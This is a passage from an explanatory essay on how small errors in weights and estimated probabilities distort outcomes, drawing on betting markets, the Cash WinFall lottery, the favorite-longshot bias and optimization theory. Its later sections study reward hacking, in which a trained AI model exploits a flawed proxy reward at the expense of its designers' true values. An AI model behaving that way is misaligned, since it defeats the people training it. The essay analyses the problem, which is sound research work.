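In the largest simulation, the bets that the rule selected also won less often than the consensus predicted. For randomly chosen bets, the consensus predicted that 38.9% would win, and 38.9% did. For the selected bets, it predicted 45.9%, but only 44.4% won. With more than 56,000 bets, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance. One explanation is that a bookmaker whose odds stand out sometimes knows something the others don't. The margin of 0.05 was still large enough to leave a profit. In the second simulation, the selected bets won more often than predicted, 47.6% against 46.5%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

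A few months after the real betting began, the bookmakers started to restrict the accounts. They held some bets for manual inspection, then usually refused them or offered to take less than the usual $50. One bookmaker set a maximum of $1.25. Kaunitz and colleagues had broken no rules and could still find mispriced odds, but they gave up because of the restrictions.

### A payoff rule set by hand

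Players of the Massachusetts lottery game Cash WinFall found a mistake in the payoffs. They didn't need to estimate any probabilities, because the chance of matching the numbers in a fair draw is known exactly. Tickets cost $2, and the jackpot was for matching all six numbers drawn. If the jackpot reached $2 million and nobody won it, the money "rolled down" to the smaller prizes. According to The Boston Globe's *Mass. Lottery Officials Helped High Rollers See Windfalls* (2012), the prize for matching five numbers could then be ten times its usual $4,000.

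Players chose six numbers out of 46, so about 1 ticket in 39,000 matched exactly five. In an ordinary week, the $4,000 prize for matching five added about 10 cents to a ticket's expected value. When that prize rose to $40,000, it added about $1.02, or half the price of the ticket, and the prizes for matching fewer numbers rose as well.

James Harvey, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was comparing lottery games for a final-semester project in January 2005. He told the state's Inspector General that he needed only a few days to work out that one game, Cash WinFall, could be profitable, according to The Tech's *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012). Harvey's group was one of several that played it heavily. They spent $40 million on tickets over seven years and won an estimated $48 million, according to the Inspector General's findings reported in The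 Tech's *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall's flaws* (2012). That is an average of $2.40 for each $2 ticket, an edge of 20%.

The groups bought in bulk to reduce their dependence on luck. The Tech's *Massachusetts lottery woes* (2011) describes a Michigan couple in their seventies, Marjorie and Gerald Selbee, who spent $307,000 each at two small shops over three days in July 2011. With about 300,000 tickets, they could expect to match five numbers about eight times. Someone who bought ten tickets before a roll-down had the same edge but would probably have lost money.

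At least once, players created the opportunity themselves. In an August 2010 draw that the Boston Globe called "a game for one", the MIT group bought enough tickets to push the jackpot past $2 million before its rivals noticed that a roll-down was coming.

The flaw would have been hard to see in the game's overall accounts, because a lottery keeps its share of every ticket sold and Cash WinFall paid out less than it took in. But some of the money that regular players staked in ordinary weeks funded the prizes in roll-down weeks, and so went to the syndicates. Lottery officials knew for years that a few groups were winning most of those prizes. UPI (2012) reports that officials were willing to bend the rules so that the groups could buy hundreds of thousands of tickets, and that one supervisor asked in an email how to join "the club" after retiring. The Inspector General investigated only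 after *The Boston Globe* reported on the game in 2011, as the Office of the State Treasurer's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General* acknowledges.

The lottery case is the closest one here to a badly weighted reward. The lottery wrote its own payoff formula, which overpaid only in certain conditions, and players learned to seek out those conditions and even to produce them. The lottery also had little financial reason to fix the formula. By analogy, a designer who checks only a reward's average behavior could miss the same kind of fault.

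### How many bettors have skill

Profitable bettors are easy to find after the fact, since somebody wins every bet. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck in *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), a working paper on the large prediction market Polymarket. They used the market's transactions from 2023 to 2025, which cover 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method in detail.

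The skill test covered only accounts that traded on at least ten events. For each account, it kept the events, prices, sizes and times of all trades and randomly switched which side the account took. Trades on the same event switched together, because betting that one candidate will win and another will lose is really one bet. The test repeated this 10,000 times and classed the account as skilled if its real profit was higher than in at least 95% of the random versions. An account that made a fortune on a single event can't pass, because half of its random versions would have taken the same side.

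| Group | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners (profit not distinguishable from chance) | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers (loss not distinguishable from chance) | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers (worse than chance) | 6.4% |
| Market makers, who offer prices to both sides | 0.1% |

The 3.14% comes to 54,477 accounts, and some of them must have been lucky, since about 1 in 20 accounts that traded at random would pass this test. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found better evidence of skill when they divided the events at random into two sets and repeated the test. Of the accounts classed as skilled on one set, 44% were also skilled on the other, compared with the roughly 5% expected from luck alone. Studies of mutual-fund managers have found about 10%. But because the events were divided at random rather than by date, the result provides little evidence about whether an account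 that was skilled in one year will be skilled in the next.

Total profit was a poor guide to skill. The lucky winners collected about 69% of all gains, and according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed skill. Some large winners had presumably just made large bets that won by luck.

The test also doesn't show how a skilled account gets its results. Nechepurenko points out that it would treat someone who is good at pricing basketball bets the same way as someone who trades on classified information. The test also misses people who use inside information only once, so Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a separate screen for new accounts that bet heavily on one event and then went quiet. That screen flagged 1,950 accounts, but nobody has established how many belonged to insiders.

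*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* gives more reason to doubt that skill lasts. It covers 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and finds that the top 1% of users took 76.5% of the profits. An account's performance in one month only weakly predicted its performance in the next, and according to the study, even that weak link may result from which accounts stayed in the sample. Successful traders tended to post their own prices and wait for someone to accept them, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices on offer. Some of the best results may therefore come from better prices rather than better forecasts.

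## The favorite-longshot bias and its explanations

Bolton and Chapman's small bets looked profitable only when they excluded longshots. Errors in estimating low probabilities are one likely reason, but longshots are also usually worse bets than favorites, even for someone who picks horses at random. Researchers have measured this favorite-longshot bias since the 1940s and still disagree about its cause.

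### Racetrack evidence since 1949

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) credits the first measurement to Griffith's 1949 psychology article, *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*. Griffith took up to 1,386 American races from 1947 and grouped the horses by their odds. If a group's odds are right, the number of winners times the decimal odds should equal the number of horses in the group, after a correction for the takeout of about 13%. For example, 100 horses at odds of 5 should include 20 winners.

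Overall, the odds followed the horses' chances closely, but horses with a chance above about 16% won more often than their odds implied, and horses with a lower chance won less often. Griffith then repeated the analysis on all the races of August 1934 and got nearly the same curve, with the crossover at 18%. Bettors had far less money in 1934 than in 1947, so the error didn't seem to depend on how well off they were.

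*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) covers all 6.4 million horse starts in US races from 1992 to 2001. American tracks quote odds as the profit on a $1 bet, so 100/1 means decimal odds of 101. Betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%, betting at random lost 23%, and betting on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%. The pattern was much the same in Australia and Britain, although British odds came from bookmakers and American odds from pools. Bets on favorites still lost money, so avoiding longshots wasn't enough to make a profit.

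### Losses on cheap Kalshi contracts

Bürgi and colleagues found the same bias on the prediction market Kalshi. They collected prices for 46,282 contracts from the exchange's opening in 2021 through April 2025, leaving out those with less than $1,000 in trades. For each contract they took the last price before closing and, where available, earlier prices at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days. Every trade has a "yes" buyer and a "no" buyer, so they counted the price each one paid, which gave them 313,972 prices.

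Events whose contracts had higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But on average, buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

The errors behind these losses are only a few cents, but a small error greatly changes the return when the odds are long. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is overpriced by two cents and returns −40% before fees. The same two-cent error on a 50-cent contract would lose the buyer only 4%. Kalshi's fee also takes a larger share of the price of cheap contracts. It is about a third of a cent at either 5 or 95 cents, which is nearly 7% of the lower price but well under 1% of the higher one.

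This arithmetic also explains how the average return could be about −20% even though, before fees, traders' gains and losses must cancel out because they only pass money among themselves. The average gives every contract equal weight, whatever its price. In the example, the buyer on the other side pays 95 cents for a contract that wins 97% of the time, for an average return of 2.1%. The two buyers' average gain in cents is zero, but the average of their returns, −40% and 2.1%, is about −19%.

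Traders who posted offers (makers) lost an average of 9.6%, while those who accepted them (takers) lost 31.5%, after the fee that only takers paid. Takers also bought 56.5% of the worst contracts, those priced at 10 cents or less. Makers earned 2.6% on contracts priced at 50 cents or more.

Bürgi and colleagues found that the bias persists where more money is at stake. They sorted the contracts into five groups by trading volume and found it in all five. It was strongest in the group with the least trading and differed little among the other four. When they sorted the contracts by average trade size, the bias was strongest where trades were largest. But it appeared weaker in 2025 than in 2024, so it may be fading as the market grows.

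### How grouping changes the Polymarket result

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to March 2026. They counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and those at 90 cents or more as favorites, and calculated what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had held it to the end. They averaged these returns in three ways (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

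| What gets equal weight | Longshots | Favorites |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% (−47.0 to 8.3) | 0.83% (0.60 to 1.07) |
| Each contract | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | 0.28% (0.24 to 0.31) |
| Each event | 4.1% (1.3 to 6.9) | 0.39% (0.35 to 0.44) |

The largest loss is also the least certain, since its interval includes zero. Buyers paid an average of only 1.17 cents for these longshots, so an error of 0.23 percentage points produced a 19% loss.

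Longshots lose money when returns are averaged over contracts but make money when they are averaged over events, because a single event can have many contracts. "Presidential Election Winner 2024", for example, had a separate contract for each candidate. Suppose one event has a single longshot contract that returns 20%, and another has nine that each return −10%. The average over the ten contracts is −7%, but the average over the two events is +5%.

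In the Polymarket data, events with many contracts tended to have worse longshot returns, so giving each event equal weight, instead of each contract, raised the average return by about 10 percentage points. Weighting events by the money spent on longshots, instead of equally, lowered the average by 23 points, because people spent more on longshots in events where the returns were poor. The dollar-weighted figure is the best guide to what bettors lost as a group, but it doesn't describe a typical event.

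The bias also varies by subject. In politics, longshots lost 16% by contract and 46% by dollars, and in cryptocurrency markets they lost 15% and 13%. Sports, which supplied more than half the contracts, was the clearest exception. Longshots there gained 2% by contract and 18% by dollars, but both confidence intervals include zero. The data therefore show no bias against sports longshots, but they don't establish that sports longshots are good bets.

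In *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Two days before the daily peak, prices of 10 cents or less overstated the chance of winning by about 0.9 percentage points. Six hours before the peak, prices between 75 and 95 cents overstated it by about 10 points, so late buyers of favorites overpaid, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Qiu and Qiu suggest that traders become too confident once they have ruled out most temperatures, but they didn't have data on individual traders to test this.

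### A taste for risk or a misjudged chance

The oldest explanations are that bettors know the true chances but accept worse average returns for a shot at a big win, or that they overestimate small chances.

Bets on a horse to win can't tell these two explanations apart. If bettors like risk, the odds should settle where

p × U(D)

is the same for every horse, with p the true chance, D the decimal odds and U(D) the value that bettors put on a win at those odds. If they misjudge chances but don't care about risk, the odds should settle where

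w(p) × D

is the same for every horse, with w(p) the chance that bettors perceive. Snowberg and Wolfers point out that with a suitable choice of U or w, either formula can reproduce any pattern of returns. Their own data fit a curve for w that turns a 1% chance into about 1.6% and leaves a 50% chance almost unchanged.

They separated the two explanations with bets on combinations of horses, such as the exacta, a bet on which horse will come first and which second. Suppose one horse is at 4/1 and another at 9/1, with implied probabilities of 20% and 10%. If the first horse wins, the second one's chance of beating the rest is 10/(100 − 20), or 12.5%. The chance that they finish in that order is 0.20 × 0.125 = 2.5%, which corresponds to odds of 39/1. The same calculation gives 44/1 for the reverse order.

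Bettors who judge each step separately should produce about these odds, because win bets at 4/1 and 9/1 have similar returns and so involve little misjudgment. Bettors who like risk should accept shorter odds, because they would treat an exacta at around 40/1 like any other equally risky bet. The average odds on such exactas were 39/1 and 44/1.

Snowberg and Wolfers compared the two models' predictions with actual prices for three types of combination bet:

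| Bet | Average error, taste for risk | Average error, misjudged chances | How often misjudged chances came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta (first two in order) | 34% | 28% | 58% |
| Quinella (first two in either order) | 39% | 36% | 54% |
| Trifecta (first three in order) | 100% | 57% | 71% |

The misjudgment model has smaller errors each time, but both models' errors are large. The test also assumes that bettors judge the steps one at a time. If they instead misjudged the chance of the whole combination, they would set the same prices as bettors who like risk, and the test couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

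The Polymarket data don't fit either explanation neatly. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe argue that misjudgment should matter most for very small and very large chances. But the biggest gaps between price and outcome, 6 to 7 percentage points, were at prices around 35 and 60 cents. Below 10 cents, the gap was never much more than half a percentage point.

They also looked for people with a special taste for longshots. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. Their return was −22%, about the same as everyone else's −20%. A small group of longshot enthusiasts doesn't explain the losses, although a milder taste for risk across bettors in general could. Inexperience doesn't explain them either, since even the most experienced fifth of accounts lost 22% on longshots.

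### Disagreement among bettors

A betting pool can have the bias even if bettors are right on average and don't care about risk. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe Ali's 1977 model, in which bettors disagree and each stakes the same amount on the horse they think is the better bet.

Suppose a race has two horses, there is no takeout, and the favorite's true chance of winning is 75%. Bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so the average estimate is correct. If the favorite had 75% of the money, only half the bettors would think it worth backing, and its share would fall. The share settles at two-thirds, because two-thirds of the bettors put the favorite's chance above that. A bet on the favorite then returns 0.75/0.667 − 1, a gain of 12.5%, and a bet on the longshot returns 0.25/0.333 − 1, a loss of 25%.

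Bürgi and colleagues tested whether disagreement alone could explain the Kalshi returns. In their model, takers have more extreme beliefs than makers and pay more to trade immediately. If beliefs are right on average, makers should profit at takers' expense and earn their best returns on cheap contracts. But makers lost money on cheap contracts too.

The model fits only if the average belief also leans from the true chance toward 50%, by 6% to 12% of the distance between them. With a lean of 9%, people on average put the chance of an event at about 7% when it is really 3%. Bürgi and colleagues call this bias modest, although the estimate in this example is more than double the true chance.

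### Bookmakers and insiders

Another explanation applies only to bookmakers. Shin argued in 1991 that bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves against insiders who already know the winner. If an insider stakes $100 at decimal odds of 50, the bookmaker loses $4,900, whereas the same bet at odds of 2 loses the bookmaker $100.

In a simple version that Ottaviani and Sørensen work through, a single bookmaker sets the price of a contract that pays 1 if a horse wins. Insiders have a share z of all the betting money, and the other bettors' beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the horse's chance is q, the most profitable price is

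m = √(q / (1 − z))

A bettor without inside information gets back an average of q/m, or √((1 − z) × q), per unit staked. This return rises with q, so favorites are better bets than longshots.

But the same formula suggests that insiders don't cause the bias in this version. If z is zero, the average payback is √q, which still rises with q. Insiders lower the payback on every horse by the same proportion, and the difference between horses comes from the bookmaker's lack of competition. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that perfect competition removes the bias here, because the payback becomes 1 − z for every horse. They also report that competing bookmakers can produce the bias if insiders have some information about the race but don't know which horse will win.

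Bookmakers may well contribute to the bias in their odds by protecting themselves against insiders. That protection can't be the general explanation, because the bias also occurs in American betting pools and on Kalshi, which have no bookmaker.

### Misleading odds from the track

In *Parallax and Tax*, Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019) propose that racetracks mislead some bettors. Before betting opens, a North American track publishes "morning-line" odds, its oddsmaker's prediction of the final odds. These don't affect payouts, but bettors who lack a better source may use them to judge each horse's chances.

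Green and colleagues collected the morning-line odds for 238,297 starts at 30 tracks between 2016 and 2018. The oddsmakers ranked the horses well but understated the differences in their chances, and they rarely set odds longer than 30/1. Odds of 30/1 imply a chance of about 3%, but only 83 of the 7,869 horses with that morning line won (1.1%). Horses with a morning line of 1/1 had an implied chance of about 40% but won 56% of the time.

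The final odds had a severe favorite-longshot bias at tracks with badly miscalibrated morning lines, and little or none at tracks with accurate ones. Across the 30 tracks, the correlation between the size of the morning-line errors and the average return from random betting was −0.63, or −0.61 after adjusting for some tracks having more longshots than others. This variation is hard to explain by a taste for risk or a tendency to overestimate small chances, unless bettors at different tracks have very different psychology.

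Green and colleagues built a model with two groups of bettors. The first group believes the morning line and bets accordingly, which puts too much money on longshots. The second group knows the true chances and bets later, mostly on favorites. This second group corrects only part of the error because it has to pay some of the takeout.

They used this model to predict the return at each level of odds, without adjusting it to fit the returns. Its predictions were off by an average of 3.8 cents per dollar bet. A model based on a taste for risk was off by 9.2 cents and one based on misjudged chances by 7.0 cents, even though both were fitted to the data. To get even that close, the taste-for-risk model had to assume that bettors would give up a sure $100 for a 50% chance of slightly more than $123.

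The evidence is still a correlation across 30 tracks, which may differ in other ways. But it fits earlier studies that found no favorite-longshot bias in Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand, where tracks publish ratings instead of morning-line odds. Griffith mentioned that the American tracks of the 1940s also displayed experts' odds when betting began, so misleading odds could have contributed to the original finding.

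Morning lines can't explain the bias on Kalshi or Polymarket, because neither has a track oddsmaker. They also can't explain why bookmakers' odds on American team sports generally have the opposite bias, with favorites the worse bets. Green and colleagues conclude that the bias has different causes in different markets, which seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

### Rare events in a hand-set reward

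If people who set payoffs by hand make similar mistakes, their errors could be systematic rather than random, and proportionally largest for rare events. This is an inference from studies of betting, none of which included people who design rewards.

The arithmetic, at least, carries over to reward design. Suppose a designer believes that a system will fail in 2% of its attempts and wants failures to lower the reward by an average of 1 point per attempt. The penalty for each failure should then be 50 points. If the true failure rate is 1%, the average reduction is only 0.5 points, half of what the designer intended. If the designer instead estimates a rate of 51% and the true rate is 50%, the same error of one percentage point changes the average reduction by only 2%.

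It is much less certain whether designers misjudge rare events, and in which direction. Most of the bias comes from crowds of bettors, while one person or a small team usually designs a reward. The morning-line oddsmaker is a closer match, because this is one professional choosing numbers by hand, and those numbers made longshots look too likely to win. But Green and colleagues estimate that misleading morning lines raise some tracks' betting income by as much as 25%, so the oddsmakers' errors may be deliberate. Designers can also run the system and count how often it fails, so they mainly have to guess about failures too rare to show up in testing.

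## Why a small error in a weight can change behavior a great deal

A 1% error in a weight can change behavior by about 1%, or it can make the optimizer switch to something entirely different. The result depends on which alternatives are available and how quickly the returns to each one diminish.

### All the effort on one task

Suppose a model splits a fixed amount of effort between two tasks, with a share e going to the first, and each task pays in proportion to effort. With weights of 1.01 and 1, the reward is

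R = 1.01 × e + 1 × (1 − e) = 1 + 0.01 × e

The reward keeps growing until e, the share of effort spent on the first task, reaches 1, so the best policy puts all its effort into that task. If the first weight drops to 0.99 while the second stays at 1, the best policy puts all its effort into the second task. If both weights are exactly 1, every split of effort earns the same reward.

Diminishing returns make the change gradual. If each task's return is the square root of the effort, the reward is highest where a little more effort would earn the same on either task, which gives

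e / (1 − e) = (w₁ / w₂)²

Weights of 2 to 1 then produce a split of 80% to 20%, and weights of 1.01 to 1 produce a split of about 50.5% to 49.5%.

Sudden jumps also occur when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), describes an agent that can reach a large prize only by passing through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. After the prize, it spends a long time in a common state with zero reward. In a version with invented numbers, the prize is 50 and a round trip takes 100 steps, one of them in the intermediate state, so the agent averages (50 − 1)/100 = 0.49 per step.

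Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because it leads to the prize. A round trip earns 0.51 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so the optimizer stays there forever. Under the original reward, this loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible result. Any reward for the intermediate state above about 0.51, only 1% of the prize, has this effect.

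Van Roy explains the jump geometrically. The average reward is a sum of the shares of time spent in each state, weighted by the states' rewards. The achievable shares form a triangle, and the weighted sum is highest at a corner. As the rewards change, the optimum stays at one corner and then suddenly moves to another.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the source of the example, proves that a standard method of learning rewards from human choices can make the same mistake. People tend to favor an intermediate step because of what it leads to, but the method can treat the step as valuable in itself.

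A large change in behavior doesn't always cause a large loss. If the designer values two tasks equally and their returns are proportional to effort, putting all the effort into one loses nothing. More generally, if the proxy reward gets every policy's average score right to within δ, the policy that maximizes the proxy is at most 2δ worse than the best one, because the proxy score can be at most δ too low for the best policy and δ too high for the selected one. In the three-state example, the proxy reward for staying in the intermediate state is too high by 2 points per step. That error is small compared with a prize of 50 but large compared with 0.49, the most the agent can earn per step.

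### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose a model can follow one of three policies, scored on correctness and brevity. A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.45, 0.45). With a weight of w on correctness and 1 − w on brevity, their rewards are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weighting gives C the highest reward, even though neither A nor B beats it on both scores.

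On a graph with the two scores as axes, policies with equal reward lie on a straight line. Maximizing the reward means sliding that line outward to the last available policy it touches. C lies behind the line joining A and B, so the sliding line always passes C before it reaches at least one of A and B. Das and Dennis (1997) show in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* that weighted sums can reach every part of a trade-off curve only if the curve is convex, meaning it has no dents like the one at C.

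Das and Dennis also explain why evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced results, even on a curve without dents. Each weight selects the point where the curve has a particular slope, and the slope may change quickly in one stretch and slowly in another. Jiang, Huang and Chen measured this unevenness in *SURF* (2026), using Deep Sea Treasure, a simple game where the player must balance the value of treasure against travel time. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighboring results was 17 times the smallest. When they trained a small language model to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the source, the ratio was about 6.

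Following A half the time and B half the time can restore balance, giving average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which are higher than C's on both measures. But each answer is still either correct or brief, so mixing doesn't help someone who needs both in the same answer. The weights alone also don't reliably produce an even mix, because at w = 0.5 every mix of A and B earns the same reward, and at any other weight either A or B alone earns the most.

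A KL penalty makes the change gradual. Jiang and colleagues show that with this penalty, some weight selects each point on the trade-off curve, and behavior shifts smoothly as the weight changes. For a single choice, the best model gives each output a probability proportional to

π_ref × exp(R / β)

where π_ref is the output's probability under the reference model, R is its weighted reward and β is the multiplier on the penalty. If the reference model chooses A, B and C equally often, the results are:

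| β | Weight on correctness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With the weaker penalty, changing the weight by 0.05 moves the model from choosing A and B equally often to choosing A almost every time. C remains common under the stronger penalty only because the reference model often chose it.

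*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) still treats dents as a problem in language-model training and proposes changing the weights as it proceeds. This needn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, because their result concerns the best of all possible random policies, and a real network may not be able to reach all of them.

A nonlinear reward can favor C. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, it is 0.45 for C and zero for A and B. The rule has to apply to each answer separately, because an even mix of A and B averages 0.5 on each score and would beat C if the rule applied to averages.

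Nonlinear rewards have had mixed results in practice. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) tested several rules for combining objectives on trade-off curves with large dents. The most robust was a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule, which penalizes the largest shortfall from an ideal score. But in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), an ordinary Tchebycheff rule and a weighted sum both missed many solutions found by an algorithm designed to learn the whole curve. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that nonlinear rewards fit poorly with PPO, a common training algorithm that assumes a fixed, linear signal of how good each action is.

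### Selecting the largest errors

Searching through many strategies tends to find ones whose reward is too high, even if the errors in the reward average zero. Suppose the strategies are equally good, and the reward for each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The reward for the highest-scoring strategy is then too high by an average of about 1.5s among 10 strategies, 2.5s among 100 and 3.2s among 1,000. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

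Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers strategies of different quality. The selected strategy scores at least as high as the truly best strategy, but its true value is no higher. Since the error in the best strategy's score averages zero, the selected strategy's score is on average at least as high as its true value.

The overpayment shrinks when the strategies really differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give results for three strategies with evenly spaced true values:

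| Gap between neighboring true values | Average overpayment | Chance of selecting the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85s | 33% |
| 1s | 0.54s | 73% |
| 2s | 0.21s | 92% |
| 3s | 0.07s | 98% |

The original paper had put the overpayment at a gap of 1s at only 0.22s, because of a mistake in the simulation.

How much the selected strategy is over-rewarded also depends on the correlation between errors. Suppose two equally good strategies are each over-rewarded or under-rewarded by 1 point with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one strategy is over-rewarded 75% of the time, and the selected one is over-rewarded by an average of 0.5 points. If the errors are always the same, the average is zero, because an error that affects every strategy equally can't influence the choice. If they are always opposite, one strategy is always over-rewarded and the average is 1 point. For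 normally distributed errors with the same positive correlation ρ between every pair, the average excess reward is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

A wrong weight produces correlated errors because it over-rewards similar strategies by similar amounts. Suppose a reward gives length a weight of 0.1 when it should give it none. Among 1,000 equally good answers whose length scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the longest gets the highest reward. Its length score is about 3.2 above average, so it receives about 0.32 more reward than the average answer. Reducing the weight to 0.01 cuts this excess to about 0.03, but the optimizer still chooses the same answer. The choice would change only if the answers differed in quality or the reward included another term.

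Benter corrected for the same effect in betting by blending his model's odds with the public odds. Smith and Winkler similarly recommend combining each estimate with prior expectations before choosing.

### Tasks that the reward omits or underpays

Economists have studied the same problem in workers' pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. In the model, if two tasks compete for the same attention, a worker does both only if a little more effort earns the same on each. When nobody can measure creative thinking, the way to get more of it is to pay less for test scores.

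Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus can be zero. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without attention to detail, and that the contractor will put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage and doesn't care whether that effort goes into punctuality or detail. Any bonus for punctuality would then draw all the effort away from detail.

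A language model likewise learns useful habits by predicting text, before any reward applies. By analogy, a weak reward or a strong KL penalty might preserve qualities that nobody scores. But the proof doesn't carry over directly, because a model has no wage and no preference for a moderate amount of work.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the theory to AI. It assumes that a model divides limited effort among several qualities, that the reward covers only some of them, and that returns diminish. The model behaves as if it maximized a blend of the reward, with weight λ, and the designer's true values, with weight 1 − λ. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, the reward gives the correct weight to one and omits the other, λ is 0.5, and returns follow the square root. The scored quality then counts twice as much as the other in the blend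 and gets 80% of the effort. The total value is 1.34, only about 5% below the 1.41 that an equal split would give.

Wang and Huang prove that, under these assumptions, an omitted quality never gets more effort than it should. Only relative weights matter, however, so they are wrong to state that a scored quality gets too much effort whenever its reward weight exceeds its true weight. If three qualities each have a true weight of 1 and their reward weights are 10, 1.1 and 0, the second gets only 3.5% of the effort in the same square-root model with λ at 0.5, when it should get a third. Effort that improves several qualities at once would reduce such distortions.

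*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm can result from omitting a valued attribute from the reward. Its example is a recommendation system with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four scores, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best result is 5 on each, for a total of 20.

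Suppose the system starts with scores of 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the proxy reward counts only revenue and engagement. Optimizing the proxy may raise the total at first, if the scores pass near 5 each. But if scores can't be negative, the proxy is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1, lower than at the start. If the proxy included all four attributes with weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1, the total at its optimum would be about 19. In this example, doubling two of the weights lowers the total by 5% from the best possible, while omitting two attributes lowers it by 29%.

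In the general model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any such incomplete proxy eventually drives the true value below whatever level one names. The theorem requires several assumptions:

- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute that people value.
- All the attributes compete for shared resources.
- The optimizer pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
- An omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
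- Pushing attributes far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen with diminishing returns.

In the recommendation example, the floor of zero limits the loss. The theorem also concerns omitted attributes, so it doesn't imply that a complete reward with slightly wrong weights leads to disaster.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. The paper proves that if all stochastic policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones doesn't remove the problem.

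The proof relies on the fact that average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Suppose the true weights on two parts of a reward are 1 and 1, and the proxy uses 1.01 and 1. Giving up one unit of the first part for 1.005 units of the second raises the true reward by 0.005 but lowers the proxy by 0.005. When all random policies are available, small trades like this always exist unless the two rewards agree completely.

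With a finite list of policies, there is always a proxy that differs from the true ranking but is still unhackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the third room is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, more than cleaning the third alone.

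The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will find a harmful policy, or how much harm one would do. Two policies can make a proxy hackable even if their true rewards are almost equal. A proxy also counts as hackable if the only policy it underrates is one that training would never discover, such as one in which a dishwashing robot solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The proof also applies only to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that don't depend on earlier history.

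*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. Using weights of 1.01 and 1 instead of 1 and 1 makes the proxy hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but under this one it counts as reward hacking only if the optimized policy gets less true reward than the base policy.

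## How training changes the weights the designer wrote

So far, a weight has meant a number in the reward formula. A part's effective weight is its actual influence on learning, which depends on both that number and how much the part varies among the answers the training algorithm compares.

### How GRPO uses a reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models, compares a model's answers to the same prompt:

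1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. The reward function scores each part of each answer, multiplies the scores by their weights and adds them.
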